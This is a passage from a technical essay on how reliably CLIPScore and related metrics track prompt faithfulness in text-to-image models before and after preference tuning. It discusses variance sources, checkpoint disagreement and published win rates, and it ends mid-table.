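Saxon and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether scores fall as errors accumulate. It compares two orderings and equals 1 when they agree completely. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to measure how well scores separate neighbouring groups of images. This is the largest gap, over all possible cut-off scores, between the shares of the two groups that fall below the cut-off, and it equals 1 when the groups' scores don't overlap. The table gives both statistics as percentages. ALIGNScore is a similarity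 score like CLIPScore but uses a different model, and GPT-4V is the model that answered the questions for TIFA and DSG.

| Metric | Ordering, all images | Ordering, generators' own errors | Ordering, photographs | Separation, generators' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 90.3 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 62.6 | 70.2 | 87.9 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 61.6 | 73.7 |
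| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.6 |

CLIPScore did well on images with the generators' own errors. Of the fourteen combinations of TIFA or DSG with an answering model, only four ordered those images better, and none separated them as well. The combinations with GPT-4V also needed roughly a million times as much computation as CLIPScore. On photographs, though, CLIPScore did much worse than DSG at ordering the images.

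The separation figures favor continuous scores. When each group contains one image, the statistic is 1 if the two scores differ at all, even in the fourth decimal place, while a question-based score that gives both images 75 gets 0. The groups average only 3.4 images, and two groups of three scores drawn at random from the same distribution already have an expected statistic of 0.57. The statistic also doesn't reflect which group scored higher, so it would be just as high if the worse images did.

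The ordering figures have the opposite bias, as Saxon and colleagues acknowledge. For four images with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation, whereas 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 give about 0.95, although both sets order the images correctly. CLIPScore rarely produces ties, so this bias slightly lowers its ordering figures. They are still the better guide because they at least require the scores to move in the right direction.

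These results show that CLIPScore often falls as errors accumulate, which is consistent with the bag-of-words account. If a prompt asks for a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear, a score that ignores word order can still register that the bear is missing. But CLIPScore could be completely insensitive to a less common error, such as an object in the wrong position, and an average over 165 prompts could hide this.

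### Correlations with properties of the prompt

Ross and colleagues correlated four metrics with properties of the prompts. For prompts from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, scores on TIFA, DSG and the related metric VPEval all fell as prompts got longer, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.94. CLIPScore's correlations with length ranged from −0.10 to 0.50, depending on where the images came from. Its correlations with sentence complexity were weak, between −0.01 and 0.23, which they take as support for the view that CLIP works more like a bag of words.

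They then looked at three properties they call visual. Concreteness is how directly the senses can perceive what a word names, and imageability is how easily the word brings a picture to mind. The third is the share of the prompt's words that name an object class in ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. CLIPScore's correlations with all three were between −0.12 and 0.12, and most of the other metrics' correlations were also weak. Ross and colleagues infer that the metrics may make too little use of visual information.

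The inference doesn't follow, because all three properties depend only on the words of the prompt. "Two red cubes on a blue table" is equally concrete whether the picture shows red cubes or orange ones. Even a perfectly accurate metric would correlate with concreteness only if generators did better or worse on concrete prompts. Testing sensitivity to the image requires keeping the prompt fixed and changing the picture. The paper contains a little evidence of that kind. Its average scores for the same prompts vary with the generator, so the metrics must respond to the images in some way.

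The correlations with length may still help to explain why untuned SDXL scored differently on two sets of prompts.

### What has changed since 2024

CLIPScore could compete with question-based scores in a 2024 result, but it can no longer compete with the best of them. Leiter and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "a white sheep" and "a blue sheep", and generated images for each. In one version of their test, the prompt stays fixed and the image changes, as they do for an evaluator. A metric passes if the best of five images made for the prompt scores higher than the best of five made for the altered prompt.

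On pairs that differ in one property, CLIPScore passed about 73 per cent of the time, PickScore 82 and VQAScore 86, where guessing would give 50. The paper rescales these figures so that guessing scores 0. CLIPScore was the weakest of the six metrics in every version of this test. Some of the gap may come from prompts longer than the 77-token limit and from images that did not follow their prompts.

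Leiter and colleagues built a smaller set that avoids both problems. They wrote short prompts in eight difficult categories, including counting, body parts, negation and spatial relations, and a person removed every image that did not fit. When choosing between images, CLIPScore had an average accuracy of at most 70 per cent, while VQAScore's was at least 85 per cent. People were 97 per cent accurate on a sample that also included choices between prompts.

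Two points help reconcile the newer findings with T2IScoreScore. BVQA, an older question-based metric, was in the same weak group as CLIPScore and PickScore, so the advantage belongs to newer methods such as VQAScore rather than to question-based metrics in general. The two tests also emphasise different errors, and CLIPScore detects a missing teddy bear more easily than a ring painted on the wrong finger.

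### A test with minimal-error pairs

An evaluator can measure what a particular score registers by making pairs of images that differ in one error. The prompts should resemble those in the real evaluation, and the errors should be the ones that tuning is supposed to correct. For "two red cubes on a blue table", the correct picture could be paired with these:

| Error | Incorrect picture | What published tests suggest for CLIP-based scores |
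|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Two red cubes on the floor, no table | Usually detected |
| Wrong colour | One red and one orange cube on a blue table | Often detected |
| Swapped colours | Two blue cubes on a red table | Close to chance |
| Wrong count | Three red cubes on a blue table | Unreliable |
| Wrong position | Two red cubes under a blue table | Close to chance |

The two images in a pair should be as similar as possible apart from the feature being tested, because even slight changes to an image can considerably affect CLIPScore, according to *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025). Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues made such pairs for *VisMin* (2024). They changed an object or its colour by masking it and having an image model repaint only that area. They changed counts by erasing one or more objects, and positions by moving objects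 within a planned layout. Five annotators then checked the results, and at least four had to agree. Only 26 per cent of the synthetic images passed the first check, for looking natural and matching their captions, so the evaluator should make many more pairs than the test requires. The finished set of 2,084 examples in four categories is public and is a reasonable substitute for evaluators who can't make new pairs. On this set, CLIP and similar models did relatively well on objects and attributes, had trouble with counts and fell below chance on spatial relations.

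Alternatively, the evaluator can generate many images for one prompt and sort them by hand, as Leiter and colleagues did. The errors are then ones the generator actually made, but the images also differ in other ways, so each prompt needs several pairs.

The evaluator then scores both images in a pair against the same prompt, using the same CLIP checkpoint as in the real evaluation. The prompt's wording should stay fixed, since *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can affect the results even when the meaning stays the same. For each kind of error, the evaluator counts how often the correct image scores higher and records the average difference in score. With 100 independent pairs, guessing would produce 59 or more correct results less than 5 per cent of the time.

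Two kinds of control pair make the results easier to interpret. In the first kind, one object is the wrong one. *ReCLIP* (2022) describes an early test of spatial relations that included such pairs. If a score fails on them, something is probably wrong with the set-up, such as a mismatched prompt. The second kind uses two correct pictures, one of them with extra detail that the prompt didn't mention, such as wood grain on the table. If the plainer picture scores higher much more than half the time, the score penalises unrequested detail on these prompts, and the average difference gives the size of the penalty.

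The average difference for an error is also g in the forecast, the rise in the score per correction. Suppose the correct image scores higher in 84 of 100 pairs for colour, with an average difference of 1.2 points, and in 52 of 100 for position, with an average difference of 0.05 points. If tuning corrects the colour in a net six images per hundred, the mean score should rise by 0.07. If it corrects the position in the same number, the expected rise is 0.003. An unchanged mean score would then be weak evidence that colours had not improved, provided the noise is well below 0.07, and no evidence about positions.

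## Measuring the noise in the score

Scoring the same picture against the same prompt twice with the same CLIP checkpoint gives the same CLIPScore, apart from rounding differences between machines. Repeating a rating is a sensible check on human raters, whose answers vary, but repeating a CLIPScore only confirms that the calculation is fixed. It doesn't show whether a rise of 0.08 after tuning would also appear in a new set of pictures from the same two models.

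### Where the noise comes from

The random seed sets the noise a diffusion model starts from, so a new seed gives a new picture. One picture for "two red cubes on a blue table" may show two red cubes, and the next may include an orange one. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over three pictures per prompt because two pictures made from the same prompt can receive different scores.

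The choice of prompts can also change the measured gain. Untuned SDXL scored 2.5 points higher on one set of test prompts than on another, and tuning may help with some prompts more than others.

The score also depends on the CLIP checkpoint and on how the picture is prepared. CLIP's usual software shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, so an object near the edge of a wide picture may not affect the score. Shrinking can also remove a lot of detail. *JoLT* (Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making large, densely detailed pictures, used images 4,096 pixels wide, and CLIP received them at about one eighteenth of that width.

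Finally, the score can change with features of the picture unrelated to its meaning, such as an object's position in the frame.

Errors from seeds and prompts are as likely to raise one model's score as the other's, and they shrink as the evaluator adds pictures. Adding pictures does not reduce errors that come from the peculiarities of the scoring checkpoint or its response to an irrelevant feature, because these can shift the score in the same direction on every picture from the tuned model.

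### The smallest detectable change

Psychologists and medical researchers measure the random part of the error with the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Reliability is the share of their variance, from 0 to 1, that is not noise. The evaluator can estimate reliability for seed noise by running one model twice on the same prompts, with new seeds the second time, and correlating the two sets of scores.

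The smallest detectable change for a single picture is then

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The √2 accounts for error in both the "before" and "after" scores, and the 1.96 is used because random differences exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5 per cent of the time. For a mean over n prompts, with one picture each, the evaluator divides the result by √n.

Koroglu and colleagues report that, for one of the methods they compared, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores (100 times the cosine) had a standard deviation of 4.00 over 200 prompts. They did not measure reliability, so this example assumes 0.75. The standard error of measurement is then 4.00 × √0.25, or 2.0 points, and the smallest detectable change is 5.5 points for one picture and 0.39 points for the mean over 200 prompts. A rise of 0.08, as in the MaPO case, is about a fifth of the smallest detectable change in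 the mean.

This calculation assumes that the two sets of pictures have unrelated seeds, and it covers only seed noise. It can show whether two models differ on these particular prompts. To judge whether they would differ on other prompts, the evaluator also has to know how much of the variance comes from the prompts and how much from the seeds.

### Splitting the variance: an invented example

This table shows invented scores for a test with four prompts and two seeds. The evaluator scored the untuned model's pictures with checkpoints A and B, and the tuned model's pictures with A only.

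| Prompt | Seed | Untuned, checkpoint A | Untuned, checkpoint B | Tuned, checkpoint A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 29.5 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30.5 | 23.0 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 36.5 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 37.0 |

For the untuned model and checkpoint A, two pictures of the same prompt differ only in their seed, and the variance of their two scores is half the squared difference between them. This gives 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 for the four prompts, which average to a seed variance of 2.5.

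The prompt averages are 29, 32, 35 and 36, and their variance is 10. Part of that variance is seed noise, because averaging two pictures per prompt only halves the seed variance. Subtracting the remaining half leaves 8.75 for differences between prompts.

Checkpoint B scores the same eight pictures 6 points lower on average. This average shift is harmless if the evaluator scores both models with the same checkpoint. But the drop ranges from 4.5 to 7.5 points, so the checkpoints also differ in how they score individual pictures. The variance of the eight drops is 0.86. Each drop includes noise from both checkpoints, so one checkpoint accounts for half the variance, or 0.43.

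| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 8.75 |
| Seeds | 2.50 |
| Checkpoints, after removing the average shift | 0.43 |

(The figures for prompts and seeds come from checkpoint A alone and therefore include some of the 0.43. Statistical software for mixed models can separate them.)

The reliability of a single picture's score is 8.75 / (8.75 + 2.5), or 0.78, and the standard error of measurement is the square root of the seed variance, 1.58. If the evaluator had chosen more varied prompts, with a variance of 47.5, reliability would have risen to 0.95, but the standard error would still have been 1.58. A high reliability may therefore only mean that some prompts are much easier than others, so the standard error is more useful to evaluators who want to detect a small change.

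### Why matching prompts and seeds helps

Most of the variance in the example comes from differences between prompts, and an evaluator can remove it by testing both models on the same prompts. If the tuned scores had come from four other prompts, the average rise from 33.0 to 33.5 would have a standard error of 2.16, because both averages would depend on which prompts were in each set.

With the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract first and average afterwards. The average changes on the four prompts are 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is still 0.5, but the standard error drops to 0.41. In general, for tuned scores T and untuned scores U,

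Var(T − U) = Var(T) + Var(U) − 2 × Cov(T, U)

where Cov, the covariance, is large when prompts that score high with one model also score high with the other. For the prompt averages in the table this is 8.67 + 10 − 2 × 9, or 0.67. (A rise of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.41 is still weak evidence, since four prompts are very few.)

Matching the seeds removes part of the remaining noise in the score. On prompt 2, the tuned model's picture from seed 2 scores 4 points more than the untuned model's picture from seed 1, but 3 of those points come from the seed. With matched seeds, the tuned model gains 2 points on seed 1 and 1 point on seed 2. Matching helps more when tuning has changed the model only slightly, because two similar models that start from the same noise usually produce pictures with a similar layout, so chance affects both scores in much the same way. After heavy tuning, the pictures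 may have little in common, and matching helps less. The two runs also need the same resolution and sampling settings, or the starting noise may differ even with the same seed.

The remaining variance in the changes can be split like the variance in the scores. With n prompts and k seeds per prompt,

variance of the mean change = (prompt variance + seed variance / k) / n

where both variances now refer to the changes. In the example they are 0.48 for prompts and 0.38 for seeds, much closer together than before. More prompts reduce both terms, but more seeds reduce only one of them. Eight prompts with one seed each would have given a standard error of 0.33, compared with 0.41 for four prompts with two seeds, from the same number of pictures.

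### How much seeds and prompts matter in published tests

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran eleven generators with five seeds each on *WISE*, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. A vision-language model rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings rather than a similarity score. It runs from 0 to 1, and consistency counts for 70 per cent. The standard deviation of a generator's average score across the five seeds ranged from 0.0014 to 0.0231, with a median of 0.0046.

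Eight of the eleven generators kept the same rank with every seed, and Niu and colleagues conclude that seeds don't affect their main comparisons. That is reasonable for generators far apart in quality, such as SD1.5 at 0.276 and SDXL at 0.358, but tuning usually produces smaller differences. SDXL's standard deviation was 0.0087. If a tuned version varied as much and the evaluator ran each model once with unrelated seeds, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.024. For FLUX.1-schnell, the noisiest generator, it would be 0.064. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so some of the difference in noise between generators may be due to chance.

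These results don't show how noisy CLIPScore is, because they were measured with a different score. An evaluator can estimate CLIPScore's noise by running the untuned model a few more times with new seeds.

However, repeating seeds on a fixed set of prompts leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) make this point in *VANTAGE-Bench* about vision-language models that interpret footage from fixed cameras. They ran one model three times on five tasks and found standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.42 points on a scale of 100. They also estimated how much scores depended on the test items by resampling the items with replacement 10,000 times and recomputing the score each time. For the same model on event verification, a task with 163 items, the 95 per cent interval was ±7.64 points. This corresponds to a standard error of 3.9, more than twelve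 times the standard deviation across seeds.

Bhat and colleagues call item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty. That result was almost inevitable in their test, because they set the models to choose the likeliest output at every step, which leaves the seed little to influence. Seeds matter more in an image generator. Bhat and colleagues also report intervals for single scores, and much of that uncertainty would cancel in a comparison of two models on the same items. Their point that no number of seeds can show how a result depends on the prompts still applies to image generators. For a tuned generator, the evaluator has to measure whether seeds or prompts contribute more uncertainty.

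### Agreement between CLIP checkpoints

Koroglu and colleagues scored 1,600 pictures with two versions of CLIPScore, one using ViT-B/32 and the other ViT-L/14. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.61. If the versions were equally good forms of one test, 0.61 would estimate the reliability of each. Their ViT-L/14 scores typically have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. At that reliability, the standard error of measurement would be about 2.2 points, and the smallest detectable change for one picture would be about 6.2 points.

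If the disagreement were random, averaging over 200 prompts would reduce it from 6.2 to 0.44, but the averages show that it isn't. The table gives these averages for the four methods that Koroglu and colleagues compared, with the ViT-B/32 scores converted from CLIPScore to 100 times the cosine similarity.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| DemoFusion | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| SEGA | 32.4 | 30.5 |
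| ResDiT | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| JoLT | 31.2 | 27.9 |

Both checkpoints rank the methods in the same order. But ResDiT and JoLT are only 0.08 points apart with ViT-B/32, the same size as the difference in the MaPO case, and 1.7 points apart with ViT-L/14. An evaluator using the smaller checkpoint would call them tied, while one using the larger checkpoint would report a clear loss of faithfulness. JoLT deliberately adds fine detail that the main prompt doesn't mention, and the checkpoints may respond to it differently. ViT-L/14 divides a picture into squares 14 pixels wide and ViT-B/32 into squares 32 pixels wide, so the larger model processes the image in finer pieces. Preference tuning can also add detail, so the checkpoints could disagree about tuned models in the same way.

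These were difficult conditions for CLIP. The prompts averaged 36 words and included at least four unrelated things, some exceeded the 77-token limit, and the images lost most of their detail when shrunk. The images also all came from one underlying generator, and correlations tend to be lower when the things being compared are similar. Agreement may well be better on a mixed collection of images with ordinary prompts. But a tuned model and its untuned version are also similar, so the narrow range is realistic for a test of preference tuning.

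Agreement among different kinds of score was weaker still. Koroglu and colleagues compared nine measures of faithfulness, including the two CLIPScores, two versions of DSG and VQAScore, and found a mean correlation of 0.245. The two DSG versions reached 0.88, but no pair from different families exceeded 0.48. Hard prompts could have inflated the agreement by lowering every score together, but removing each prompt's average left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.249. Koroglu and colleagues infer that the scores measure substantially different things. Noise could also produce low correlations, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Either way, a flat CLIPScore is a poor guide to whether another faithfulness score would change.

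Scoring both models' pictures with at least two checkpoints is a precaution that takes little compute. If only one checkpoint's scores change after tuning, the change reflects something specific to that checkpoint, and the evaluator can't yet attribute it to the pictures.

### Edits that move the score but not the meaning

In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how irrelevant features affect scores. They edited pictures and captions in ways that should not affect how well they match. The pictures were real photographs from three large collections, each with one prominent object, and the captions were simple ones of the form "There is a dog". They scored every pair before and after the edit with CLIPScore, the related PAC-S, two learned caption scores and a judge based on GPT-5.

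Pictures were flipped upside down, rotated by 10 degrees, or edited by cutting out the object and moving it to another corner of the same background. Captions were given extra adjectives, such as "American" or "expensive", that could not be confirmed or refuted from the picture. Three annotators judged each of 480 pairs. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3 per cent of pairs and equally good in 96.6 per cent. Only 160 of the pairs involved a flip, a move or a rotation, while the rest involved blur or wording.

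For CLIPScore and photographs from COCO, the median changes were:

| Edit | Median change in CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Flipping the picture upside down | +6.9% |
| Object at bottom right instead of top left | +8.3% |
| Rotating the picture by 10 degrees | +5.1% |
| Adding "American" to the caption | +1.2% |
| Adding "African" | −7.0% |
| Adding "cheap" | +2.0% |
| Adding "expensive" | −6.2% |

On SDXL's score of 36.36, a change of 6.9 per cent is 2.5 points, about thirty times the difference in the MaPO case. Blurring the photographs changed the scores much less than moving the object did, so loss of detail doesn't explain the effect. Agarwal and colleagues also checked for visible seams around the moved objects, and the effect remained when they removed the images with the worst seams. They don't explain why an upside-down photograph should score higher. The GPT-5 judge's scores shifted by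 almost the same amount as CLIPScore, which is surprising because the two scorers are so different.

Object size seems to matter even more, but the figures conflict. According to the text, scores are 6 to 9 per cent lower for very small and very large objects than for those that fill 50 to 70 per cent of the frame. But the listed CLIPScore medians are 0.449 for the smallest objects, 0.621 for the middle band and 0.527 for the largest, which would be losses of 28 and 15 per cent. The medians by category run from 0.83 to 0.92, higher than the median for any size, although both sets are apparently for COCO photographs. The direction of the size effect is therefore more trustworthy than its amount. The effect was also measured by comparing different photographs, not by resizing an object within one.

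### What "ranking flip" means in the audit

Agarwal and colleagues report that such edits could reverse the order of two systems 0.7 per cent apart in up to about 37 per cent of cases, the figure for PAC-S when objects are moved. For CLIPScore, the figures are 36 per cent for moved objects, 28 per cent for upside-down pictures and 18 per cent for rotation.

A reader might take this to mean that a third of close leaderboard results are unreliable, and the paper's own discussion encourages that reading. But the calculation uses single images and compares no real systems. Agarwal and colleagues took the score changes that their edits had caused, drew two at random, and counted how often one exceeded the other by more than 0.007, their gap of 0.7 per cent on a scale from 0 to 1. (Their appendix also mentions rates above 70 per cent for a smaller gap. This can't be right, because either of two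 random draws is equally likely to be the larger, so the rate can't exceed 50 per cent.)

Averages over many pictures are far more stable. If the score changes are normally distributed and independent across pictures, a flip rate of 36 per cent for single pictures falls to about 5 per cent for averages over 20 pictures and to less than one in a million for averages over 200. The audit therefore gives little reason to expect random differences in layout to reverse a comparison based on hundreds of prompts.

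If both models place their objects in the same way, position affects both scores equally, and the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The wording effects also cancel, since both models receive the same prompts. But the effect of position doesn't cancel if tuning systematically changes the composition. Suppose that tuning moved the main object from the top left to the bottom right in a net three pictures per hundred, and that the effect on photographs holds for generated pictures. Each move would raise a picture's score by 8.3 per cent, or 3 points, and the average would rise by 0.09 with no improvement in faithfulness. A tuned model that draws its subjects larger could gain in the same way. Voters may well like such close-ups, in which case the score would rise along with preference, but the rise wouldn't be evidence that the pictures follow their prompts any better.

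Agarwal and colleagues propose subtracting from each score an amount based on how much the score changes under the edits. This correction halves CLIPScore's typical response to the spatial edits, from 5.4 to 2.7 per cent, and hardly affects how well the score predicts which of two captions people prefer. But it is not meant to remove the effects of object size or category, so it leaves one of the more likely consequences of tuning uncorrected.

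Evaluators can check composition by using an object detector to measure the position and size of the main subject in both models' pictures. If these measurements differ between the models, evaluators can compare scores only on prompts where the two pictures have a similar layout, or crop the pictures so that the subjects fill a similar share of the frame and score them again. A rise in score that disappears after either adjustment probably came from the framing.

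## Computing how far the score moves in tuned models

CLIPScore rises after some kinds of preference tuning. On the same prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's score by 1.17 points and MaPO raised it by 0.08, on a scale of 100 times the cosine similarity. A second research group got nearly the same results. Published scores like these show how far CLIPScore usually moves and whether it moves less than other scores computed on the same images.

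### Before-and-after scores for SDXL

Kang and colleagues generated 2,500 pictures with SDXL and 2,500 with each tuned version, using five seeds for each of 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts. They scored the pictures with CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and LAION Aesthetics, the last of which is computed from the picture alone. For MaPO and Diffusion-DPO, they used the developers' released checkpoints. They trained a third model with DSPO, another method that learns from human preference data. The table gives each tuned model's win rate over SDXL, with the change in mean score in brackets.

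| Score | MaPO | Diffusion-DPO | DSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.6% (+0.08) | 60.7% (+1.17) | 59.6% (+1.25) |
| PickScore | 54.3% (+0.07) | 72.6% (+0.45) | 70.0% (+0.44) |
| HPSv2 | 66.2% (+0.29) | 73.3% (+0.60) | 72.2% (+0.69) |
| ImageReward | 63.5% (+0.12) | 68.1% (+0.23) | 73.4% (+0.33) |
| LAION Aesthetics | 67.5% (+0.14) | 50.9% (−0.01) | 47.8% (−0.04) |

If all 2,500 comparisons are independent, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 1 point. If the five comparisons for a prompt always come out the same way, the standard error is 2.2 points. Under either assumption, CLIP's 60.7 per cent win rate for Diffusion-DPO is far above chance, while its 49.6 per cent for MaPO is within one standard error of 50.

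Diffusion-DPO raised the CLIP score and left the aesthetic score unchanged, while MaPO did the reverse. Since the CLIP score rose clearly for Diffusion-DPO on the same prompts, it can detect at least some effects of tuning. This makes it more likely that MaPO mainly changed how the pictures look, which would help explain its success in the Imgsys votes. It isn't proof, because MaPO may have corrected errors that CLIP hardly registers, such as wrong positions, and its ImageReward score also rose.

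Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, tested the same two released checkpoints while developing their own method, DMPO. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL's CLIP score rose from 36.09 to 37.22 with Diffusion-DPO and to 36.15 with MaPO. As before, Diffusion-DPO did better on CLIP and MaPO did better on aesthetics. Diffusion-DPO's win rate was 61.8 per cent by CLIP and 51.0 per cent by aesthetics, while MaPO's was 51.2 per cent by CLIP and 66.6 per cent by aesthetics.

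The two groups agree less well on other prompts. With prompts from HPDv2, Diffusion-DPO's gain in CLIP score was 0.41 points for Kang and colleagues and 1.15 for Li and colleagues. One known difference is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Kang and colleagues set it to 5 for SDXL, and Li and colleagues to 7.5. Whatever the cause, someone who relies on a published gain for a checkpoint can be wrong by a factor of nearly three. Prompt counts for the same test set can also differ. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) counts 424 prompts in the Pick-a-Pic v2 test split, not 500.

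### From a win rate to a standardised difference

A rise of 1.17 in CLIP score and one of 0.45 in PickScore are in different units. An evaluator can make them comparable by dividing each mean change by the standard deviation of that score's changes across pictures. The result is the standardised paired difference, which medical researchers call the standardised response mean.

A win rate is enough to estimate it if the changes follow a normal distribution. Let m be the mean change and s the standard deviation of the changes. The share of pictures whose score rises is then

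win rate = Φ(m / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Applying the inverse function to both sides gives

m / s = Φ⁻¹(win rate)

Spreadsheets compute Φ⁻¹ with functions such as NORM.S.INV. For Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, CLIP's win rate of 60.7 per cent gives 0.27 and PickScore's 72.6 per cent gives 0.60. By this measure, the CLIP score moved 45 per cent as far as PickScore. It moved less than half as far as HPSv2 (0.62) and more than half as far as ImageReward (0.47).

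The next table shows the same calculation for other base models tuned with Diffusion-DPO. SD3.5-M is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer and stronger generator than SDXL.

| Base model | Prompts | Tested by | CLIP | PickScore | CLIP as a share of PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Kang and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.60 | 45% |
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Li and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.66 | 46% |
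| SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Kang and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.76 | 23% |
| SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Li and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.62 | 46% |
| SD3.5-M | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Li and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.29 | 33% |
| SD3.5-M | HPDv2 | Li and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.21 | 91% |
| SD3.5-M | PartiPrompts | Li and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.23 | 140% |

"Less than half" fits SDXL and SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, but it doesn't hold for the CLIP score in every case. On PartiPrompts, more than 1,600 prompts written to test a wide range of abilities, the CLIP score responded more strongly than PickScore to the tuning of SD3.5-M. PickScore's developers trained it on choices between pictures from older generators, which may make it less responsive to pictures from newer ones.

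How strongly the CLIP score responds also depends on the task. Li and colleagues used SD1.5 to edit existing pictures by adding noise and then removing it under a new prompt. On 1,000 editing instructions, DMPO's win rate over untuned SD1.5 was 75.5 per cent by CLIP and 81.3 per cent by PickScore, or 0.69 and 0.89 after conversion. The CLIP score therefore responded almost 80 per cent as strongly as PickScore, perhaps because an edit mostly changes what the picture shows. But CLIP compares the edited picture only with the text, so a model that discards more of the original can also score higher.

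### Where the conversion misleads

The conversion assumes, for convenience, that score changes are normally distributed, but this assumption is likely to fail when tuning corrects errors. Suppose that tuning restores a missing object in 10 of 100 pictures and raises each of their scores by 5 points. Of the other 90 scores, half rise and half fall, all by negligible amounts. The win rate is 55 per cent, which converts to a standardised difference of 0.13. The true standardised difference is 0.33, because the mean change is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the changes is 1.5.

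The win rate understates a gain that comes from a few pictures, but a change in lighting or texture can affect nearly every picture a little and produce a high win rate. Some of PickScore's apparent advantage over CLIP could come from this difference in how many pictures change, rather than from greater sensitivity.

A win rate and a change in the mean can even indicate opposite directions. When Li and colleagues tested SD3.5-M on HPDv2 prompts, Diffusion-DPO lowered the mean CLIP score from 37.33 to 37.22, although the tuned model won 57.8 per cent of comparisons. A few large drops in score would explain this. Jiang and colleagues use win rates as their main measure because they consider them much more robust than absolute scores. A few extreme values have little effect on a win rate, but in a test of faithfulness those values may come from the pictures that tuning corrected or ruined. An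 evaluator who has the individual scores should calculate m / s directly and report the win rate next to it.

Kang and colleagues' error bars allow a second estimate that doesn't rely on win rates. They give SDXL's mean CLIP score as 36.36 ± 0.13 and its mean PickScore as 22.27 ± 0.03. If these are standard errors over 2,500 pictures, multiplying them by √2500, or 50, gives standard deviations of 6.5 and 1.5 points across pictures. Dividing Diffusion-DPO's mean gains by these gives 0.18 for CLIP and 0.30 for PickScore, so the CLIP score now responds about 60 per cent as strongly. (Rounding in the error bar for PickScore means that the share could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent.)

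The gap is narrower because one calculation divides by the spread of scores across pictures and the other by the standard deviation of the changes. The win rates imply that Diffusion-DPO's changes have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points for CLIP, two thirds of the spread across pictures. For PickScore the figure is 0.75, half of the spread. Pairing each picture with its tuned counterpart thus removes less of the noise from CLIP scores than from PickScores. CLIP's weaker response is due partly to this extra noise and partly to a smaller average movement.

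The same 4.3 points give a rough estimate of the smallest change the test could detect. The standard error of the mean change is 0.09 if all 2,500 changes are independent and 0.19 if the five changes for each prompt are identical, so the smallest detectable change is between 0.17 and 0.38 points. MaPO's rise of 0.08 falls below that range, but the true gain could be as high as 0.25 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The test shows that MaPO moved the score much less than Diffusion-DPO did, but doesn't rule out some effect.

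### A flat score from a weak training run

In one row of Li and colleagues' results, tuning SDXL with DSPO raised its ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.68 but its CLIP score only from 36.09 to 36.15. On its own, this row might suggest that the model improved and that the CLIP score failed to detect the improvement.

Kang and colleagues also trained SDXL with DSPO, and their version gained 1.25 points by CLIP. The win rates suggest that the two training runs differed in strength. By PickScore, Li and colleagues' version beat SDXL 56.3 per cent of the time and Kang and colleagues' version 70.0 per cent. By ImageReward, the figures were 60.5 and 73.4 per cent. The run with the flat CLIP score was weaker on the other scores too, so it says little about CLIP in particular. (Li and colleagues list the same mean PickScore for DSPO as for Diffusion-DPO, 22.56, which fits badly with win rates of 56.3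 and 74.5 per cent and may be a copying error.)

### Comparing one tuned model with another

Developers often compare a new tuning method with an older one, and the differences are then smaller. Li and colleagues compared DMPO with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts. DMPO won 67.0 per cent of comparisons by HPSv2 and 61.2 per cent by ImageReward, but only 51.5 per cent by PickScore and 50.8 per cent by CLIP. On SD1.5, where DMPO's advantage was larger, it won 73.4 per cent by PickScore and 56.8 per cent by CLIP.

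Sometimes the scores put tuned models in a different order. Kang and colleagues developed a variant of Diffusion-DPO that updates the reference copy of the model during training, within limits, instead of keeping it frozen. These are their results for SDXL on HPDv2 prompts:

| Tuned model | PickScore | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
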